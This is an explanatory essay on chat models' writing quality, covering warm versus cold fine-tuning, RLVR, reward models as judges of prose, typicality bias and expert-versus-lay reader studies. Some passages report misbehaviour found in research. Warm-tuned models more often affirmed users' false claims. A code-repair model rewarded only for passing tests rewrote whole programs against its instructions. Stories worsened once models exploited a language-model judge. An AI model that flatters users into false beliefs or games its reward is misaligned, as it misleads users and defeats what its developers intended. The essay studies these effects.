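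Careless retraining can make a model worse, so the researchers checked the warm copies for general damage. The copies refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on MMLU and a test of school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 points to 7.

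In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations but rewrote the replies to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Qwen and GPT-4o changed little, and the larger Llama improved slightly. If retraining on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold versions should have made them too.

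*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply from October, objects that the experiment also needed copies trained on the same conversations in no particular tone. The objection is fair, because the cold tone could have offset errors caused by the retraining itself. Suppose retraining on these conversations adds 4 points of error whatever the tone, warmth adds another 3.4, and coldness removes 4. The warm copies would then be 7.4 points worse and the cold ones unchanged, roughly as the researchers found, but warmth would account for less than half of the increase.

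The objection does not explain the difference between the warm and cold copies, since both learned from the same conversations. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their two styles may differ in more than warmth. The cold replies were also direct, and directness alone might make a model more willing to contradict someone. When they instructed two of the models to be warm instead of retraining them, errors also rose, but by a smaller amount and less consistently, according to the preprint.

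None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all of them learned warmth by imitation. Developers can also use reinforcement learning that rewards a kind tone and a correct answer together, which might avoid the trade-off. The researchers who wrote the reply have started to study reinforcement learning for empathy, with further rewards for length and response quality.

### Whether tone can be separated from content

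In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the warm copies scored nearly as well as the originals on MMLU, but they more often told people that false claims were true. This matters to the style explanation because it suggests that a developer can't always change a model's tone without affecting what the model tells people. Adjusting the votes for tone would leave those errors in the answers. The experiment didn't ask anyone which model they preferred, so it can't show that warmth makes people prefer a model.

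The evidence doesn't show that GPT-5 had to be unpopular to be accurate. Two of the three cold copies were only about as accurate as their originals. Claude's thinking versions ranked well above GPT-5 on Showdown while reasoning at length, and nobody has shown that the qualities that made them more popular also made them less accurate.

The Showdown results give the style explanation its best support so far, because OpenAI's versions differ in rank much more than Claude's do. But they don't show that the two GPT-5 versions gave equally good answers that differed only in style. GPT-5 may also have given more or less detail than people wanted, or answered a narrower question than the one they meant. Testing this would require rewriting GPT-5's answers in the layout and tone of GPT-5 Chat, without changing any claims, and putting both sets to a blind vote. If the rewritten answers did no better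 than the originals, the problem would be the content of GPT-5's answers.

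## GPT-5.2's writing: training for tasks that can be checked

At an OpenAI town hall for developers in January 2026, Sam Altman took a question about GPT-5.2's writing, which users had called unwieldy and hard to read compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, which he thought was justified, because it had "limited bandwidth" and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

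Altman had no obvious reason to invent a fault in his own company's product, so his answer is good evidence that OpenAI also thought the writing was poor and that it had worked mainly on other things. His answer fits the launch announcements, in which OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, and GPT-5.2 as a model for spreadsheets, presentations and code.

His answer is weaker evidence about the cause, because it is more comfortable for a chief executive to say the company chose its priorities than to say its training method went wrong. He didn't say what the limited bandwidth was, and it could have been staff, computing power or data. Users were also comparing GPT-5.2 with a different model, rather than with a GPT-5.2 that had skipped the extra coding and reasoning training, so their comparisons don't isolate the effect of that training. Not everyone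 disliked the result, since GPT-5.2 Chat ranked first on Scale's voting site in March.

### Why mathematics is easier to train than essays

Mathematics and coding suit RLVR because a program can mark the answers. For example, the model might answer the earlier question of what remainder 7^100 leaves when divided by 13 eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If two attempts end in the right answer, 9, the program gives each of them a score of 1 and each of the other six a score of 0.

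The training software then compares each attempt with the group's average, as in the example of the shopkeeper's website. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, also divide the difference by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software makes every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, within limits. In Deshpande and colleagues' settings, it stops raising a token's probability after a 28% increase and stops lowering it after a 20% decrease.

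On similar problems, the model will now be a little more likely to reason as it did in the two good attempts. The developer needs only questions with known answers, not written solutions for the model to copy. The questions must be of about the right difficulty, because if all eight attempts get the same mark, the software has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing.

Now suppose the request is for an essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars. The software could carry out the same update with eight essays if it had a score for each, but there is no answer key to score them against. A program can count the words and check that an essay mentions buses, but all eight essays will probably pass, so again their scores won't differ.

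A language model can score the essays instead, and this works for a while. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write better stories by a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, with a language model as the judge. The stories kept improving by that criterion throughout 200 steps of training, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Training on the remainder question has no such turning point, at least for the answer itself, because a correct answer is exactly what the developer wants.

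Jason Wei, a researcher who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, calls this pattern "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. This is a rule of thumb, and "verify" has to mean more than "judge". Many people can recognise a good story they couldn't have written, and Motwani and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They had a model write several stories for one prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. More than half the time, GPT-5.2, acting as referee, preferred the chosen story to an unselected one, and it did so more often when there were more stories to choose from.

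So stories are also easier to judge than to write. But checking against an answer key gives the same verdict every time, takes almost no time or money, and doesn't reward purple prose. Training depends on these qualities because it needs so many verdicts. Even Deshpande and colleagues' small experiment needed 1,024 for each update.

Developers prefer checkable tasks even though people often ask for help with writing. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, cite OpenAI usage research in which writing makes up roughly a quarter of users' messages and about 40% of work-related ones. Coding customers may pay more, but it must also help that a coding team can see by the next morning whether its latest idea worked.

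### Neglect or interference

People who offer the checkable-task explanation often conflate two claims. The first, which Altman described, is that writing receives less work than mathematics and code (neglect). The second is that training on checkable tasks makes a model's writing worse (interference).

A new model can write worse than an old one because its developer neglected writing, even if the coding training did not interfere. A developer has to repeat much of the post-training when it builds a new model, and it may put less effort into writing the second time.

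If neglect caused the problem, OpenAI can fix it by adding some training for writing, and keep its gains in coding. If training for coding interferes with writing, each further round would do new damage that the company would have to repair.

The cleanest test would be to have people blindly compare a model's writing from immediately before and after RLVR. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for a leading model, but researchers have run similar ones on small models.

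### Stories before and after RLVR

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers published copies from every stage of training. The Think and Instruct versions were trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally with RLVR. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

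The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
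| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before RLVR. On stories, the RL-Zero versions kept about 100% of the base model's variety and won about 50% of comparisons against it, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Reinforcement learning therefore left the stories about as good and as varied as before, as expected if it neglected writing. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model, but their stories were much more alike. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from either Think or Instruct to about 2.6.

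One weakness of this result as a test of interference is that a base model tells stories badly, so RL-Zero had little skill to lose. Elsewhere, RLVR also made the wording of answers more uniform on nearly all tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, RLVR made Instruct lose diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, as the model settled on one standard way to solve them.

### Whether mathematics training spills over

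*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that imitation caused most of the damage. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of mathematics problems. Some copies imitated a larger model's solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers then tested all of them on mathematics and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

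| Training | Mathematics | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating solutions without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the other scores by 7.5 points, while imitation lowered them by 17 to 25. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives answers it already produces, whereas imitation trains it to use somebody else's wording. Huan and colleagues did find that word probabilities changed much less under reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent damage from imitation may be superficial, though. One copy trained by imitation scored about 2% on two of the four tests, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than a loss of knowledge.

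Other studies found smaller effects or effects on other skills. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that models given reasoning training straight from a base model generally forgot little, although they lost a moderate amount of general knowledge and a lot about culture. Several of those models had learned by imitation, so imitation doesn't always do as much harm as it did to Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning can also do harm. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), a model that handles images and text lost 7% on perception after training on reasoning rewards alone.

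None of these tests measured the quality of prose. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score story chapters from 0 to 100, and its results include several models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The table adds these models' scores on WildBench, which tests everyday chat requests and also uses a language model as the judge. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100.

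| Model | Creative writing | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 39.1 | −65.8 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 53.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary assistant | 49.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with a preference reward | 75.6 | 46.3 |

Training on mathematics raised the base model's creative writing score by 14 points, leaving it slightly above the ordinary assistant's. The model probably learned to give complete and orderly answers, which helps with almost any request. But as Bhaskar and colleagues emphasise, models trained on mathematics still write much worse than models trained on preferences, which have practised on the right kind of task. The lack of such practice is enough to explain the gap.

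One of their results does suggest interference. OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the mathematics models they tested, gained only 5.9 points on WildBench when they trained it further with a preference reward, ending at 21.7. The same method added 27.6 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after a short preparation on general requests. Extensive training on mathematics may have made OpenThinker2 harder to improve, but Qwen's preparation on general requests may also account for much of the difference.

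### When the unrewarded part gets worse

The strongest evidence for interference comes from a case in which the reward covered only part of the task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix faulty programs and rewarded it when the program passed its tests. They told it to correct the existing code, not to start again. After RLVR, the model fixed more programs, but it did so by rewriting them from scratch, so a programmer had to read a whole new program to find out what had changed.

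The reward was the same for a small repair and a complete rewrite, so if rewrites pass more often, training will favour them. Prose could get worse in the same way, as with the shorthand in GPT-6.2 Astra's final answers. This would fit the complaint that GPT-5.2 was hard to read.

Damani and colleagues then showed that a developer can prevent the damage. They trained a second model to distinguish human repairs from the first model's. The reward was the test result multiplied by the second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the repair, so a repair that failed its tests got no reward, however human it looked. With this reward, the first model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with RLVR alone, and its edits stayed about as small as a person's.

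### Reasoning with a preference reward

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason before it writes makes its prose worse. In their method, RLMT, the model writes out its reasoning and then its answer, as in RLVR, but a reward model scores the answer. They also trained a version of each model in the same way but without the reasoning, which amounts to ordinary RLHF, and compared the two.

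With the main training method, reasoning improved the average chat score in all four such pairs, by 3 to 8 points. In creative writing, it raised the score in three pairs, by 0.7, 3.0 and 4.8 points, and lowered it by 3.3 points in the fourth. The earlier training on example answers had a much larger effect. About 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's creative writing score from 55.0 to 78.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.3. So a model can reason at length and still write well.

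The quality of the reward model mattered more than the reasoning did. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using reinforcement learning with a weaker reward model, its creative writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3. Training with their usual reward model raised it to 80.9 instead. Training a model on writing can therefore make its writing worse, and a company with a poor reward model might reasonably decide not to try.

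DeepSeek used both kinds of reward in R1 and published the method a year before Altman's town hall. After training the model to reason, it ran a second stage of reinforcement learning in which rules scored answers in mathematics, code and logic, and reward models scored answers to general requests. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, so that preference training would cause minimal disruption to the reasoning.

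### Mixing the rewards

A single piece of writing may also need both kinds of reward. A shop might want a lively product description of no more than 100 words, and a program can check the length but not whether the description is lively. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model for writing quality with another model that checks constraints such as length. It is difficult to decide how much weight to give each.

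Suppose four drafts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for quality, and the top-scoring one is far over the length limit. If the software deducts a fixed 0.2, that draft still scores 0.7, which is above the new average of 0.55, so training makes overlong drafts more likely. A deduction of 0.5 would lower its score to 0.4, below the new average of 0.475. Liao and colleagues have the software adjust the weight of the deduction for each group of drafts so that a draft that breaks a constraint always ends up below average.

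The method was tested on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Experts preferred the resulting writing in 72.75% of paired comparisons, and the score on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, rose from 83.36% to 86.65%. Writing quality and instruction-following improved together, which suggests that training on checkable requirements does not inevitably harm prose.

### Making open tasks checkable

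Another approach is to train a model on a task that a program can mark, in the hope that this also improves its writing. Zhang and colleagues turned existing preference data into multiple-choice questions. The model sees a request with two answers, one of which is recorded as better in the data, reasons about them and picks A or B. It answers open requests better after this training, even though the training involves no essay writing. On seven tests, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained on average 2.6 and 3.29 points more than copies that had ordinary RLHF with the same number of examples and the same computing budget. Language models or programs marked these tests, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

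Training on the questions alone also made the models' answers very short, presumably because a choice between A and B needs no long answer. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by adding a preference reward, with a weight of only 0.1, on a small set of ordinary requests.

Deshpande and colleagues used the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on a board and away from others. "Platform", for example, connects chair, altar and stage. The reward is the share of target words the partner finds, minus the share of forbidden words it picks, with a deduction for words that aren't on the board. If the partner finds three of four targets and picks one of five forbidden words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

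The effect depended on the model's size. A model with 8 billion parameters improved on eight of ten creativity tests but became slightly worse at reasoning. Models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters became better at reasoning but less creative. The game rewards unusual associations, so even the largest model's gains in creativity concern only one part of good writing.

Motwani and colleagues kept a language model as the judge and tried to make that judge harder to exploit. A frozen copy of the starting model compares eight versions of each story in pairs, on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, the software adds a new criterion and gives it half the total weight, so the target changes at about the point where the earlier experiment began to go wrong. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. That corresponds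 to a lead of about 150 points on Arena's scale, though the starting model was weak, with only 4 billion parameters.

The annotators didn't compare the method with its main rival, in which a judge scores each story against a fixed checklist. GPT-5.2 compared both methods' stories with the starting model's, and preferred the new method's 73.9% of the time and the checklist method's 57.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was less favourable on another test. It preferred the new stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them slightly lower marks than the originals when it marked stories one by one.

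Some researchers call a language model's judgement a verifiable reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses the term for a judge that scores two pieces of writing from 0 to 10, and Damani and colleagues use it for one that picks the better of two stories. Calling these judgements verifiable doesn't make them as reliable as an answer key. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with their judge, its stories won more comparisons against human stories but became less varied.

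### From small models to GPT-5.2

Too little training on writing is a better-supported explanation for poor writing than interference from training on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, small models wrote stories about as well as before, or better, and they improved a good deal when researchers trained them on writing. Interference does occur, but in the clearest cases the models were trained to imitate mathematical solutions or were given a reward that ignored part of the task. Modest additions to the reward fixed two of these cases.

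Most of these models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and only Liao and colleagues used one as large as 72 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but GPT-5.2 is almost certainly much larger. The limited evidence on size is encouraging. Codenames harmed the creativity of the two smaller models but not the largest, and Motwani and colleagues' method won 54.6% of comparisons when applied to the smallest model they trained and 75.2% when applied to the largest, as judged by a language model.

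The length of training is a greater worry. Deshpande and colleagues made 230 updates and Bhaskar and colleagues about 120 in their main experiments, while a leading developer can run far more. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* warns that other abilities suffer most when reinforcement learning runs for a long time with nothing to hold the model near its starting point. Harm too small to measure in these short experiments could be obvious after 20,000 updates.

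GPT-5.2's record doesn't settle whether its writing suffered from neglect or from reasoning training. Professional writers preferred GPT-5.2 Chat to the reasoning version in Surge AI's test. OpenAI may have worked harder on the chat version's prose, or reasoning training may have damaged the other version's. Altman said in January that he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. Ten months later, Every's team called GPT-6.2 Astra a step back for writing, and Altman was again promising to work on the models' manners. Either OpenAI had kept putting other things first, or the problem is harder to fix than it would be if neglect were the only cause.

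## Creative writing experiments: whether taste can be trained

To train a model to write better, a developer needs a reward that scores good prose above merely correct prose. According to the weak-signal explanation, reward models and the human choices they are trained on separate the two poorly, so using them in training barely improves the writing or even makes it worse.

### Reward models as judges of prose

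A reward model can often pick the better of two answers by spotting a mistake in the worse one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in a pair are free of serious errors, so a judge has to choose on the quality of the writing.

Two creative writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction, and a language model expanded the drafts into full requests. Twenty language models then wrote five texts for each request. Software removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators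 preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not very different.

They then checked how often various models preferred the same text as the annotators. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest, by model and language |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Fourteen prompted language models | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
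| Three reward models that write out their reasoning first | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues emphasise the 81.8% and conclude that judging prose may require written reasoning. But that was one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of its kind scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't help the prompted language models. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at high effort, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%.

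The low average for standard reward models is more robust, although it has problems too. One of the four models was built to mark mathematics, but leaving it out raises the average only to 53.6%. Two of the models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best model chose the annotators' favourite in 62.6% of 1,200 English pairs, far more often than chance would predict. So standard reward models seem to have some ability to recognise good prose, but it is weak and inconsistent.

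Only four annotators scored the English texts, so a reward model trained on thousands of people's choices could disagree with those four and still reflect the larger group's taste fairly well.

### What an inaccurate reward does to training

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 pairs of its own stories. For each pair, the training makes the model more likely to write the story that a reward model prefers. If the reward model picks the better story 52.7% of the time, 527 of these adjustments improve the writing and 473 make it worse, for a net gain of 54. At 81.8% accuracy, the net gain would be 636, nearly twelve times as much.

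If the mistakes were random, training on more pairs could make up for them. The number of pairs needed for an equally reliable result grows with the square of that ratio, so the developer would need about 140 times as many.

A reward model's mistakes are seldom random, though. If it overrates similes, it overrates them in every story, so training keeps adding more of them. This is probably why the stories in Motwani and colleagues' first experiment eventually got worse.

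### A taste learned from Reddit

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. After training on 43,827 pairs of stories, the best reward models predicted which story had more votes in 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right in 73%.

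Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because older stories have had longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one.

This care mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs, chosen without regard to posting time, levelled off at about 65%. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that took account of posting time but not length, reached about 70% and tended strongly to score longer stories higher. The same small model did better than either after training on the 43,827 carefully chosen pairs. A company with a very large collection of carelessly gathered votes may therefore know less about its users' taste than the size of the collection suggests, which supports the weak-signal explanation.

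But the taste these models learned did not transfer well. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they preferred the story it had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. On five other collections of writing comparisons, largely of AI-generated text, the reward model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest.

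The forum's habits may explain some of this. The researchers read 50 pairs and noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. In one, a singer performs to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo, revealing that she is in the shower. A reward model that has learned to score such endings highly won't be much use for judging a eulogy.

Fein and colleagues also contradict Ying and colleagues about reasoning. Accuracy fell to 72% when Fein's team trained reward models to write out their reasons before choosing. Good judgement is more likely to come from training on the right kind of choices than from written reasoning, though Fein's team didn't test this directly by running general-purpose reward models on the Reddit stories.

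### Why familiar wording wins

A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would also copy their biases. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one such bias makes models repetitive. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, they will favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward, leaving out a noise term, as:

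reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the text under the base model)

The base model gives a high probability to wording that resembles what people usually write. If α is above zero, raters score typical text higher than its quality justifies.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

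This is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. The typical answer may also have been clearer or better organised, which would make it more helpful even if both answers scored equally for correctness.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving too far from the starting model. With the reward above, the ideal result of training is:

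new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a model has three equally good ways to open a story, and the base model would use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The quality factor is the same for all three, so only the power γ changes their shares. If γ is 3, the cubes of the original shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and the new shares are 78%, 17% and 5%. If γ is 10, the first opening appears more than 99% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

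Nobody knows what γ is for a commercial model. We can't put 0.57 straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. So the derivation explains how the bias could make a model repetitive, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

In their examples, a model asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as a name that Google's Gemma models habitually use, and Elias as common in some other models' stories.

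### Asking for five stories

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks the model for five stories and the probability of each. A model asked for one story gives the most typical one, but the most typical reply to a request for several stories with probabilities is a varied set. With this prompt, "Without a goodbye" led to stories about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

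By an automatic measure, the prompt made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One text at a time | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that asking for probabilities works about as well as just asking for many answers, or worse. In one test using questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 87% of the correct answers in 100 tries when asked for probabilities and 93% when it wasn't.

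More varied stories aren't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues found little loss of quality, but they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge it, and prompted language models judged prose poorly in WritingPreferenceBench.

The experiment does show that a model can still write in ways it seldom uses. In Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the variety of poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. Asking the model for five poems, with a probability for each, raised variety to about 30%.

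Tulu had lost more than half of its variety before it was trained on any preference data, so typicality bias in that data can't be the whole cause. Karouzos and colleagues found an even larger early loss in one version of Olmo 3. Training on examples doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model either less varied than the examples or more so, depending on the model and the data.

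### Sameness that one vote can't show

Models from different companies may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, with sculptors and pickpockets more common than weavers. In a set of answers from the original researchers, covering 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2%. So "two clusters" is a poor description, but the answers were still very repetitive. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

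Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that nobody asked people the same question. If most people would also compare time to a river, the models may be no more alike than we are. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as similar if they scored above 0.8 on a scale of similarity in meaning, but 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also pass that mark, because they respond to the same request. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity probably remains, though Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have settled how much.

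Similarity among a model's answers could widen the gap between votes and the judgement of long-term users. An Arena voter who reads that time is a river may find the metaphor apt, and can't know that the model would have said the same to almost anyone. Raters who supply preference data usually compare answers to one request, so they can't penalise repetition across requests either. Someone who writes with the model every day sees the name Elara again and again. This may be one reason Every's team was harsher on GPT-6.2 Astra's prose than blind voters have been on its predecessor's answers, though nobody has tested this explanation.

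### Trained writers against language models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides evidence that models can write better than they usually do. Its 28 human writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. They and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Writers and models got the same 20 samples of the author's work, description of the style, and detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

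The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the work of 30 living authors, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to write the passages from these descriptions, leaving out the passage that the writers had to emulate.

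The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees but no special training in writing. In each comparison, a reader saw one human and one AI excerpt, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. They made 10,920 judgements in total.

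The table gives the odds ratios and the share of choices each implies. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt.

| | Experts, style | Experts, quality | Lay readers, style | Lay readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that she picks the human one. When readers pick the AI excerpt 58% of the time, those odds are 1.38 and 0.72, and the ratio is 1.9. The experts chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one, but Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing.

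Experts preferred the human writers to the prompted models by a wide margin, but preferred the fine-tuned models to the human writers. Their preference for the fine-tuned models on quality was modest, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63%.

### Two groups of readers

The lay readers already thought the prompted models wrote better than the MFA writers. If a developer paid these readers to compare such excerpts, its reward model would learn to score the prompted models' prose higher. The reward model might predict lay readers' choices perfectly and still steer the language model away from what experts like.

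Lay readers also agreed little with each other. When choosing the better of two excerpts, one from a prompted model and one by a human, two lay readers made the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two experts agreed at least 70% of the time. A developer can average out the disagreement by using enough readers, but each lay judgement carries little information about quality, and a reward model has to learn from many thousands of them.

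Lay readers chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts over the human ones 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the prompted models. Ordinary training had therefore left out something that both lay readers and experts liked. This is evidence against the idea that companies simply give the public what it wants and that only experts mind.

Clichés may be part of what put the experts off. An AI detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, and experts tended to like an excerpt less when the detector rated it more likely to be AI-written. But the density of clichés accounted for only 16% of that relationship, and all three measured features of style together accounted for 25%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

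### Whether the ability was already there

Tony Tulathimutte's model was trained on two books and Haruki Murakami's on 22, but across the 30 authors the amount of text made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the AI. Two books are hardly enough to teach a model to write literary prose from nothing, so GPT-4o must have had most of the skill already, even though it didn't show it after its ordinary training alone or when given a prompt with 20 samples.

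These results may not generalize to other kinds of writing. The passages were only 450 words long, so they didn't test whether the model could keep a plot coherent over 300 pages. The instructions also supplied the events, taken from a real author's work, so the model only had to find the words. And all the excerpts were literary prose in somebody else's style, so they are little evidence of whether the same model could write a good essay in its own voice or a clear email.

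This kind of training is also well suited to imitation. The fine-tuned models had seen the author's complete works, while the writers received 20 excerpts and might not have read the rest. The experts preferred the models' writing much more strongly for style than for quality, as one would expect if the models had mainly become better at imitation.

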